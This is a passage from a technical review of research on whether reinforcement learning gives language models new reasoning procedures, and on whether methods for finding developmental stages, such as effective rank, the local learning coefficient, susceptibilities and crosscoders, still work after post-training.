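Post-training must have changed more than how the model uses its activations, because otherwise the probe's accuracy would not have improved. The activations must have come to represent the answer more clearly. This need not mean that a new feature formed, since a linear probe can also improve when existing information becomes easier to decode.

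The later checkpoints provide little evidence about RL, because SFT and DPO had left it few failures to fix. Running both the probe and the recall test every few dozen updates during SFT would show whether the activations improved before the answers did, the same order as when the small language model built its induction heads, or whether both improved gradually together.

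## Whether reinforcement learning builds new reasoning procedures

A model can learn a new way to solve problems using only its old circuits and features, so evidence about its internal parts doesn't settle what RL adds. Researchers have therefore also studied the solutions that models write. Yue, Chen and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that RL makes models succeed more often at problems the base model could already solve. Sun, Cao and colleagues argue in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) that RL can also produce procedures the base model couldn't carry out. Lifan Yuan and colleagues take a similar view in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reporting that RL taught models to combine functions they had been trained on separately. Much of the disagreement is over whether a model "has" a solution that it writes only once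 in thousands of attempts.

### Sampling the base model many times

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
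| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems overall.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so the researchers read its solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound.

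They also claim that the base model could already write the RL model's solutions, because it assigned them about as much probability per token as its own more typical solutions. This evidence is weaker, because it comes from solutions to only two problems and an average over tokens can hide an unlikely but decisive step. If one token in a 1,000-token solution had a probability of one in a million, it would raise the solution's perplexity, the measure they used, by only 1.4%.

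A rise in pass@k doesn't prove that RL has built a new procedure, because the model may just be making the same choices more often. Suppose a solution requires five correct choices and the base model makes each one 10% of the time. It succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, so its pass@1024 is 1%. If RL raises the probability of each correct choice to 50%, perhaps through practice on easier problems, pass@16 becomes 40%.

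In tests by Yue and colleagues, SFT on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines SFT with RL. The model first learns from a teacher's help on problems near the limit of its ability, and RL then consolidates what it learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose, but the new reasoning came from the teacher.

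### A long plateau and then a jump

Sun and colleagues wanted problems that no model could have seen in pretraining. They based the problems on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for the factories. In one family of problems, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. A 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model solved none of the 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each.

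RL that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. Rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed raised that share at first. Progress soon stopped with almost no programs fully correct, but the model was then a better starting point for the all-or-nothing reward. After the switch back to that reward, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct for about 450 updates, and then the rate jumped to nearly 100%.

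They call the jump grokking, but the model hadn't mastered its training problems beforehand, since reward on those was also low until the jump. It may still have written some correct programs during the plateau. Each update sampled 768 programs, so a success rate just under 1% would supply about seven correct ones to learn from. As in the two-answer model, RL's feedback can turn a low success rate into a plateau and then a jump without any new mechanism.

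The jump fails the test for a developmental stage. It meets the first condition because it happened at an identifiable point in training. The second is doubtful because the training reward and the test scores both count fully correct programs. The third is untested because nobody looked inside the model. On the fourth, Sun and colleagues report similar jumps in other models and problem types, but that doesn't show whether the timing repeats across seeds. The evidence on the fifth is mixed. The reward switched about 450 updates before the jump, so the switch doesn't explain the timing. A second experiment, on programs that simulate bouncing balls, had no switch and also produced a jump, near update 200. But the all-or-nothing score makes any improvement look sharper, and the 450 updates amount to about 29 passes through the 742 training problems.

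The recipe's success also depended on what the model could already do. The recipe failed on a harder family of Manufactoria problems. When the researchers replaced the partial reward with practice on related problems, pattern-matching problems led to near-mastery, but equally difficult number-comparison problems didn't.

The bouncing-ball model could combine some skills it had practised separately. It solved 60–70% of certain problems that paired two skills, such as a rotating box that also moves, up from almost none before RL, but it stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models often scored above 69% on individual skills after RL but usually failed when a problem required two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise finds that practising skills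 in isolation may not be enough to combine them, and that practising combined tasks also improves the individual skills. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can merge their parts without inventing a new line of reasoning.

### A grammar that makes every step checkable

Researchers can't tell whether a procedure that appears during RL in an ordinary language model was absent from its pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) by generating all the pretraining data themselves. They gave each of 20 letters one to three replacement strings, with no string shared between letters. An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings, and a contraction turns the string back into the letter. They pretrained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on random chains of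 these single steps.

In RL, the model received a string made by expanding a single letter many times. It earned a reward of 1 if it wrote a properly formatted chain of steps that ended in the original letter. The reward program didn't check whether each step was valid, so the model could earn the reward with invalid steps.

The model also had only 256 tokens for its answer. The ordinary chain of contractions fits within this limit at difficulty 1, but it is one step too long at difficulty 2, two at difficulty 3, and so on up to four at difficulty 5. The model therefore needed shortcuts to solve the harder problems, so it cannot simply have got better at making the same choices.

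In the published grammar, "a" can become "qs", "q" can become "nd", and "s" can become "iq". Under these rules, every step the model writes is one of four kinds.

| Kind of step | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | ndiq → qiq | Contracts "nd" to "q" |
| Macro | nds → a | Contracts "nd" to "q", then "qs" to "a", in one step |
| Parallel | ndiq → qs | Contracts "nd" and "iq" at the same time |
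| Spurious | ndi → a | No series of rules allows this |

Before RL, the model solved 62.5% of the test problems at difficulty 1, 18.75% at difficulty 2, 6.25% at difficulty 3 and none at difficulties 4 and 5, all at pass@1024. With 16 problems at each level, it failed all 32,768 attempts on the two hardest levels. After RL on problems no harder than difficulty 3, it could solve problems at difficulties 4 and 5 at pass@16.

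The kinds of step in the model's successful solutions changed during the run. At first, RL mainly strengthened primitive contractions. Macros started becoming more common around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive contractions around iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions became common after that. The model discovered new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the macros it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was drawing on a stable set of shortcuts.

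This is the best candidate for a developmental stage in RL. The developer scheduled no change at iteration 5,000, and the rise in macros accompanies higher scores on the hard problems. But the transition is gradual, and the published curves average three seeds, which can hide differences in timing. Abdulsalam and colleagues classified the steps the model wrote and did not examine its internals, so the third condition is not met.

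### Why copying successes worked less well

The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them. Both methods used the same prompts and check on the final letter. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but levelled off, while GRPO kept improving, especially on the hardest problems.

Rejection fine-tuning did try shortcuts, but many of them were spurious. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by adding up GRPO's advantages over all the answers in a group that contain a particular kind of step. If n of the G answers are correct, k₊ of the correct answers contain the step and k₋ of the wrong ones do, the total is

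√(n(G − n)) × (k₊/n − k₋/(G − n)).

Under GRPO, a step becomes more likely only if it is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. Suppose two of four answers are correct, and an invalid step appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones. The step's advantages sum to 2 × (½ − 1) = −1, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the correct answers, so the model learns to copy the invalid step along with the rest of the correct answer that contains it.

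This advantage comes from using small samples. The paper shows that with unlimited samples and tiny updates, both methods would push the model in the same direction.

### The same experiment with Qwen3

In the grammar, each macro is a fixed string, so a model could memorize it without learning a general operation. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on circuits made of true/false operations. For example, A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) simplifies to A, because ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", and B ⊕ B is always false. They gave the operations meaningless names and used SFT to teach the model what each one did and how to remove them one at a time. RL then rewarded only the correct final answer, with a limit of 128 tokens.

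The SFT model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted within the limit but rarely solved the longer ones, even at pass@1024. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of the four harder levels, respectively, at pass@16. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut, and none contained an invalid step.

The shortcuts also worked with new variable names. The model correctly used the two shortcuts that RL had required on all 42 test circuits where they applied. It used a third, which neither SFT nor RL had required, on 7 of 9 circuits. It did not use a fourth, (X and Y) or X = X, on any of the 11 circuits where that shortcut applied. The three successful shortcuts all remove a part that is always true or always false, so the model had generalized only that kind of simplification.

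These shortcuts were new to the SFT model but perhaps not to Qwen3, whose pretraining data probably included a lot of logic. SFT trained the model to remove one operation at a time, which could have suppressed an existing tendency to skip steps. Testing the original model on the same circuits in ordinary notation would show how much of the skill it already had.

### Choosing between old strategies

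RL can also make a kind of reasoning more common by teaching the model when to use it. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) studied this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. In evaluation problems, the model applies a list of operations to a known number, while in inversion problems it is given the result and must find the starting number.

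Working forwards suits evaluation, and working backwards suits inversion. The researchers ran SFT on problems of 2 to 5 steps, using examples that followed one strategy or a random mixture of both, and then ran RL on problems of 6 to 9 steps.

| Strategies in the SFT examples | Accuracy on long problems before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
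| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both strategies learned within about 40 updates to match each problem with the right one. When evaluation made up 90% of the RL problems, forward reasoning therefore rose to the same share of answers. Someone who only counted how often each strategy appeared would conclude that RL had amplified forward reasoning in general.

The single-strategy models didn't learn the missing strategy. The backward-only model improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion but stayed near 12% on evaluation. It improved by getting better at the strategy it already had, which took longer than learning to choose between strategies and required RL problems harder than the SFT examples.

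The researchers also chained several problems together. RL taught the model to solve chains of three to five problems if its SFT examples had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL gave no improvement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, in which RL taught a combination missing from the earlier training.

### Where probability moves on a chessboard

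Chess lets researchers track individual choices. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games. They then ran SFT on reasoning written as sequences of moves, and RL on puzzles with one best move at each turn.

If RL only sharpened the model's preferences, it would raise every move's probability to the same power and rescale the results to sum to 1. Squaring and rescaling probabilities of 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, for example, gives 0.73, 0.26 and 0.003. Sharpening never changes the order of the moves, so it can't make an unlikely move the most likely one. Shen and colleagues found that RL sharpened preferences on average, but this rule fitted the changes only moderately well.

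On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted correct moves from below 5% into the top three, but also strengthened wrong moves more often. These effects partly cancel, which may explain why pass@1 rose in every model while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger ones.

The researchers describe the low-probability moves as nearly absent before RL. But a move with a 4% chance of appearing in each sample has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples. Many of these "discoveries" could therefore be rare successes that RL made frequent, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

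### Predicting the result from the starting model

These studies conflict partly because they start from different models. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring how often the model writes a complete solution before RL, and how reliably it carries out each step on its own. Qu tested this on five-digit strings with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. In that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. The problems required two to four operations, and the table shows pass@1 on new problems before and after the same RL.

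| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% |

Both models carried out the separate operations perfectly after the second kind of SFT, but only Gemma learned to combine them through RL. Before RL, Gemma had failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes were apparently enough for RL to build on.

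A model therefore needed to know the steps and also occasionally combine them correctly. Qu concedes that the experiments don't show that measuring individual steps improves predictions once researchers know how often the model writes a complete solution. Measuring steps individually can also mislead, because some models that had met the second operation only inside combined problems failed when asked to do it alone, yet used it correctly in complete solutions.

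Two models with the same score before RL can improve by very different amounts during it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same RL, which rewarded correct answers, the best runs reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

They then gave rewards at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct. For OLMo 2 7B, they describe three periods. Early pretraining checkpoints barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but little with random ones. Once midtraining began, some runs improved a lot even with random rewards.

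To check that the later checkpoints weren't just producing better answers to reward, the researchers trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after the start of midtraining, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the midtraining checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 percentage points on average, while the pretraining checkpoint gained 2.9.

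Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can reveal abilities a checkpoint has but doesn't yet use. Their averages are better evidence for this than their best runs. Random rewards favour no answer on average, so runs drift in different directions, and picking the best run by its test score uses the correct answers. With the pretraining checkpoint's answers, for example, the midtraining checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but its average gain was only 4.5 points.

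### When a combination counts as new

RL without a teacher can only reinforce what the model sometimes writes, so the steps of a new procedure must come from earlier training or from chance. The combination of steps can still be new to a particular starting model. It reasonably counts as new if the starting model almost never produces it, even with far more attempts than the trained model needs, every step is valid, and the trained model can apply it to cases it hasn't practised.

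The Boolean shortcuts meet this standard relative to the SFT model. The grammar's macros meet the first two parts of it, but their arbitrary symbols make the third part hard to test. Matching problems to known strategies doesn't meet it, because the model already used both strategies. The Manufactoria programs come close, since they passed their tests on new problems of the same kind, but nobody has shown which step the model was missing before the jump.

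Pretraining influences whether RL can find such combinations. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often their pretraining chains chose a contraction over an expansion. When contractions were rare, RL never reliably produced macros or parallel steps. They then made contractions as common as in a version that had worked, but scattered them among expansions instead of placing them in a row, and RL again failed to produce many shortcuts. The model needed practice in reducing strings over several consecutive steps, although it had never seen the shortcuts themselves.

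The same RL method can therefore make one model produce its existing solutions more often and help another assemble new ones. The pretraining data for the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested probably contained many complete solutions, whereas no model's pretraining data contained a program in the Manufactoria language.

Tests of whether RL discovered a new procedure should also compare how many attempts the base model and RL each had. Sun and colleagues gave their base model 12,800 attempts at the Manufactoria test problems, but RL sampled about 345,000 programs during the plateau alone. The test would probably have missed a solution that the base model writes once in 20,000 attempts, but RL could have found it many times.

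## Whether the methods that find stages in pretraining work afterwards

Nobody looked inside the models that learned shortcuts or suddenly mastered Manufactoria during RL, so it is unknown whether their internal structure changed too. Researchers have several methods for finding such changes in pretraining, but post-training breaks some of the assumptions behind them, which affects some methods more than others.

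### What the methods assume

Finding a stage requires closely spaced checkpoints, and few researchers save enough of them. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) post-trained a Llama model with about a billion weights and saved it every 1,000 updates during SFT and every 250 during DPO. The paper left out RLVR, estimating that it would take 344 hours, about 14 times as long as SFT. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) saved checkpoints every 6 updates for DPO and every 10 to 60 for SFT, but kept at most ten per run. Ten evenly spaced checkpoints can't show how a model changes within the first tenth of a run, and that is when nearly all of the change happened as SFT taught Llama 3 3B to give neutral answers on immigration.

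Some of the methods also assume that the loss and the kind of data stay the same across checkpoints, and that each checkpoint's weights lie near a minimum of that loss. All the methods need the change to be larger than the measurement noise.

| Assumption | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely spaced checkpoints | Rarely public, but a rerun can save them | Must be a few updates apart, because runs are short | Reruns are expensive |
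| One loss and one kind of data | Holds within a run, but the data differ from pretraining | Holds within a run, but the loss is new | Fails, because the model writes its own training data |
| Weights near a minimum | Fails at the start | Can fail throughout | Fails while the reward is still rising |
| Change larger than the noise | Usually holds | Doubtful, because the weights barely move | Doubtful, because rewards vary between samples |

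DPO can violate the third assumption throughout a run because its loss may have no minimum at any finite setting of the weights. If the model can rank every pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the gap between Δ₊ and Δ₋ grows.

### Effective rank in pretraining

Effective rank, or RankMe, measures how many directions a model's activations spread over. It needs neither a loss nor a minimum, so it is the easiest of these methods to use in post-training. Researchers run the model on many texts, take the final layer's vector at the last token of each, and find the directions along which these vectors vary. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is

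exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four equal shares of the variance give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. Some studies instead use the singular values of the activations, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. With these, the second example would give 2.2, so effective ranks from different studies may not be comparable.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured effective rank at checkpoints of OLMo and Pythia models, using 15,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens. During pretraining, the loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three periods.

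1. In the warm-up, the effective rank fell quickly, and early checkpoints produced repetitive text.
2. In the "entropy-seeking" period, it grew two- to threefold. By the end, the Pythia models' predictions matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data most closely.
3. In the "compression-seeking" period, the variance became concentrated in fewer directions again. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply.

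The expansion and compression appeared in both model families, at several sizes and in both intermediate and final layers. A small linear model reproduced them, but only when some tokens were much more common than others and the vectors had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. Under squared loss, its effective rank only grew. The expansion and compression therefore seem to follow from next-token prediction on ordinary text.

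The warm-up doesn't qualify as a developmental stage because it coincides with the scheduled rise in the learning rate. The other two periods have better support. However, OLMo 2 7B may expand and compress again later in pretraining, so the number of periods isn't fixed. Effective rank also doesn't show which structure formed.

Effective rank can miss the directions that matter most to a model's performance. Li and colleagues deleted all but the ten highest-variance directions from the final vectors of Pythia-1B, and its accuracy on SciQ, a science test with four options per question, fell from 83.8% to 22.5%. When they deleted only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%. They conclude that researchers should use measures of the whole spectrum, such as effective rank, instead of looking at a few top directions. But effective rank weights directions by variance. A direction with 0.01% of the variance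 contributes about 0.0009 to the entropy from which effective rank is calculated, so losing it would change the effective rank by roughly a tenth of a percent, however much the model depends on it.

### Effective rank in post-training

Li and colleagues then followed Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that Ai2 post-trained from Llama 3.1 with SFT, DPO and RLVR. They reran SFT and DPO with Ai2's published recipe to get checkpoints from partway through each. The effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell throughout RLVR. They therefore call SFT and DPO entropy-seeking and RLVR compression-seeking, reusing the names of periods in pretraining.

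The DPO loss has the same form as the contrastive losses used to train image models to tell a matching example from a mismatched one. Contrastive training also raises effective rank.

These results show a difference between pipeline steps, but not stages within a step. The direction of change reversed only where the developers switched from DPO to RLVR, which changed both the loss and the data. A curve that only rises can still contain a plateau followed by a jump, but Li and colleagues report no boundary of this kind within a step.

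They also tested whether RLVR narrows the range of solutions a model finds. On AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model after 2,400 RLVR updates scored higher than the DPO model at pass@16, but lower than both the DPO model and an earlier RLVR checkpoint at pass@256. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern, which suggests that RLVR makes a model even less likely to solve problems it already rarely solved.

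Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search, but results on output diversity give some reason to doubt this. SFT and DPO raised Tülu's effective rank, but in Olmo 3 7B the same kinds of training usually made answers less varied. The two measures can move in opposite directions because effective rank compares activations on different texts, while output diversity compares several answers to one prompt. A model could represent different prompts more distinctly and still answer each one the same way every time.

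Li and colleagues also read the expansion in effective rank during SFT as evidence of lazy learning (the kernel regime), in which each example mostly affects the model's answer to that example. But features barely change in that regime, and a clear rise in rank means that the activations did change. The rise may come from small changes in many low-variance directions, so it isn't enough to tell which regime the run was in. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

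### Which loss to use for the LLC

The LLC measures how tightly a loss constrains the weights, so its value depends on the loss researchers choose. The SFT loss is the obvious choice for an SFT run, but a base model isn't at a minimum of that loss. If it were, the gradient would be zero and SFT wouldn't change the model.

The estimator assumes that nearby weight settings have a higher loss than the checkpoint. If the checkpoint lies on a slope, the sampler drifts downhill to better settings, and the estimate can turn negative. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, calculated this effect for one weight u with loss ½(u − b)² and a checkpoint at u = 0. The minimum is a distance b away, and the estimate is

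a/(2(a + γ)) − a²b²(a + 2γ)/(2(a + γ)²),

where a is nβ and γ is the strength of the pull back towards the checkpoint.

| Distance from the minimum, b | Estimate when a = γ = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.25 |

As training moves the weight towards the minimum, the estimate rises from −1.25 to 0.25, although the shape of the loss never changes. On a plot of an SFT run, this rise would look like growing complexity, and a reader might mistake it for a stage.

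Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the KL divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and the altered model's. The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and positive wherever the predictions differ, so every checkpoint is an exact minimum. Researchers can use the same measure after SFT, DPO and RL if they keep the texts fixed. But every checkpoint then has a loss of zero, so researchers can't weigh loss against complexity, which is how the theory explains why one solution replaces another.

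Estimating each step's LLC under its own training loss would be worse, because a jump in the LLC when training switches from SFT to DPO could come entirely from the change of loss.

### An LLC for reinforcement learning

RL needs a further change because it has no fixed dataset. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replaced the loss with regret, which is the best achievable average reward minus the agent's own. They estimate it from recorded episodes, including ones that earlier versions of the agent produced:

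Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τᵢ)/q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] g(τᵢ).

Here τᵢ is an episode, g(τᵢ) is its regret, and wᵢ is the weights that produced it. The ratio compares how likely the episode is under the weights w with how likely it was under wᵢ. It corrects for the change in the agent's behaviour, and researchers can compute it from the agent's action probabilities alone.

The ratio could be very noisy for a language model, whose actions are tokens. If changing the weights makes each token of a 1,000-token answer 1% more likely, the ratio for that answer is about 21,000. A few answers would then dominate the average.

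Elliott and colleagues prove that regret can replace the loss in the trade-off that determines which solution the posterior favours. After n episodes, the posterior switches from a simple policy to a better but more complex one when n/log n reaches the difference in LLC divided by the difference in regret. The proof requires that no episode can beat the optimal average for its starting point. This holds if the environment responds predictably and the network can represent an optimal policy. The environment is predictable in single-answer RLVR, because it only appends the token the model chose, but not when agents use unpredictable tools.

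They tested the theory on a network that moves a mouse through an 11 × 11 grid to a piece of cheese. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly. Training usually settled into three policies in turn. The LLC figures come from 25 seeds.

| Period | Policy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
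|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition the regret dropped quickly and the LLC rose quickly, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". If two policies' LLCs differed by 98, as in the first two periods, and their regrets differed by 0.1, the posterior would switch between them at about 8,900 episodes. Elliott and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training switches at that point, because the link between the posterior and gradient descent is still an open problem.

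The pattern depends on the settings. Those in the table were chosen because most runs with them passed through all three periods. When the agent discounted future rewards less, some groups of runs skipped the second policy.

These transitions nearly meet all five conditions for a developmental stage. They occur at identifiable points, appear in the behaviour and in the geometry of the regret, recur across seeds at the chosen settings, and have no scheduled cause. But the agent learned from random starting weights, so its run resembles pretraining more than post-training. Its training also had long plateaus, where the weights were probably close to a local minimum. Olmo 3's published reward curves rise steadily, so there is less reason to expect such transitions in language models.

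### Whether the LLC adds anything to curvature

Ordinary curvature is easier to interpret than the LLC. Ji and colleagues tested whether the LLC adds any information beyond curvature in Pythia-1B, using all 154 public pretraining checkpoints and a task in which the model must close nested brackets. They first removed components and observed how the predictions changed, to identify the 26 attention heads and feed-forward layers that account for most of the model's performance on the task. They then measured how tightly the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions constrained each of the model's 144 components.

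If the loss is a parabola, each direction contributes

½ × τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ)

to the estimated LLC. Here μ is the curvature, τ sets how strongly sampling favours a low loss, and r sets how far the weights may move. At τr² = 10,000, a direction with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.495 and one with curvature 0.000001 contributes 0.005, so the estimate roughly counts the constrained directions and halves the result. The curvatures in Pythia-1B had no clear gap between constrained and free directions. The count therefore kept growing as τ increased, and comparisons between checkpoints make sense only at the same settings.

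Near a checkpoint of this size, curvature explained almost all of the LLC estimate as long as the altered weights left the predictions nearly unchanged. At τr² = 10,000, the part it didn't explain was typically 0.032% of the total.

That seems to conflict with Hoogland and colleagues' finding that curvature measures detected only one of the four boundaries that the LLC marked in a small model. The sampler may explain the difference. Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampler settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the predictions, so the estimate described the loss far from the checkpoint. This wider estimate still tracked how well the model came to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a partial rank correlation of 0.46, while none of the local measures did.

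The wide sampling is a serious problem in post-training. Olmo 3 7B's entire DPO run could move a weight by only about 0.00005. If a typical weight is 0.01 and the sampler moves it by three times its size, the sampler goes 600 times as far as DPO could. The estimates before and after DPO would then average the loss over almost the same region, and sampling noise could easily hide any difference between them.

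Curvature near the checkpoint is therefore the safer measure after fine-tuning. In Pythia-1B, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in the effect of removing it (median partial rank correlation 0.51). Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weaker evidence about any one component. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates ranked components much as removal did on artificial bracket strings (correlation 0.64), but much less so on naturally occurring text (0.16). Ji and colleagues studied only a base model and one task, and nobody has yet shown that local curvature reveals stages in a post-training run.

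### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how much some property of a model would change if the training data shifted slightly. Researchers sample many weight settings near a checkpoint, as they do for the LLC. For each setting, they record the property, φ, and the loss on the data they want to add minus the loss on the current data, ΔL. The susceptibility is the negative covariance of the two, −Cov(φ, ΔL).

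Suppose three sampled settings have ΔL values of −1, 0 and 1 and φ values of 3, 2 and 1. The covariance is −0.67 and the susceptibility is 0.67. Adding more of the new data would favour the settings that do well on it, which here have a high φ, so the average φ would rise.

The same group applied this to the mouse and cheese in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026). For each starting state and each of six parts of the network, they estimated how more training on that state would change that part's contribution to the LLC.

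In the first period, the policy ignored the cheese, but the susceptibilities already distinguished starting states from which the agent could reach the cheese from those where it couldn't. They also singled out a small group of states in which the cheese was next to the top-left corner. When the researchers removed those states from the training data, 67 of 100 runs reached the final policy, compared with 89 of 100 when they removed a control group of states instead. These states evidently helped the agent move beyond the first period.

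In the last period, the agent changed internally while its policy stayed nearly fixed, so someone watching only the reward would have thought that learning had finished. When the agent first went straight to the cheese, it seemed to handle states that the second policy already solved differently from states that needed something new. The two groups of states then merged, and the overall size of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold.

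When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, 79% of 101 runs still treated one or two of the four compass directions differently from the rest, but which directions these were varied by seed. Requiring an identical internal structure in every seed would therefore have excluded this recurring split.

Elliott and colleagues also discuss extending susceptibilities to RLHF, where the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. Their definitions cover changes to the starting states, the reward function and the environment. The prompts would be the starting states, so researchers could estimate which prompts shape which layers, and how changing the reward would alter them. They would have to estimate regret from noisy samples instead of calculating it exactly.

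These methods have already been applied once to a model from the post-training pipeline. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) studied a 9-billion-weight reward model, built from Google's Gemma 2, that preferred long and heavily formatted answers. They estimated how each training pair affected the model's losses on three sets of test questions. In the hard set, the worse answer was longer or better formatted. They then reweighted the pairs to improve performance on the hard set at the expense of the easy one, where style favoured the right answer, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the hard set rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds, while accuracy on the easy set fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed.

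Susceptibilities can give useful predictions at this scale, even for a preference loss like DPO's. Wang and colleagues measured them around the trained model to correct a known bias and didn't look for stages. Finding stages would require repeating the measurements at many points in the run.

### Crosscoders across checkpoints

Minder and colleagues used crosscoders to compare a base model with its chat version. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of pretraining checkpoints, including a triplet from Pythia-1B at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations had already changed sharply, so the method describes transitions that someone has already found and can't show by itself that one occurred.

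At each checkpoint, they estimated how much deleting a feature would harm the model's choice between a right and a wrong verb, then divided each effect by the total across checkpoints. A feature that detects words ending in "-ans" scored 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so its importance declined over training. A feature for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it mattered almost only at the end. Overall, the models moved from features for specific tokens towards more general ones.

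The shares don't show whether a change was sudden, because a feature whose effect grew steadily between 4 and 286 billion tokens could have the same scores as one that appeared all at once.

Crosscoders can also miss small changes in post-training. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced the models' activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss usually rose by less than 0.2 nats. That is small compared with the difference between an early pretraining checkpoint and a finished model, but DPO might change the predictions by less. The crosscoder could then reconstruct both models this well and still miss everything DPO did. A crosscoder that reserves features for differences, like the one Kassem and colleagues built, is a better choice for comparing neighbouring post-training checkpoints.

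### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on what the researcher already knows about the run.

| Question | Method | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the outputs change abruptly, in any way at all? | Distance between output distributions, with order parameters to identify the change | Prompts |
| Did the activations start to spread out or contract? | Effective rank | Texts, layer and definition |
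| Which components became more tightly constrained? | Curvature of the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions | Texts and scale of the weights |
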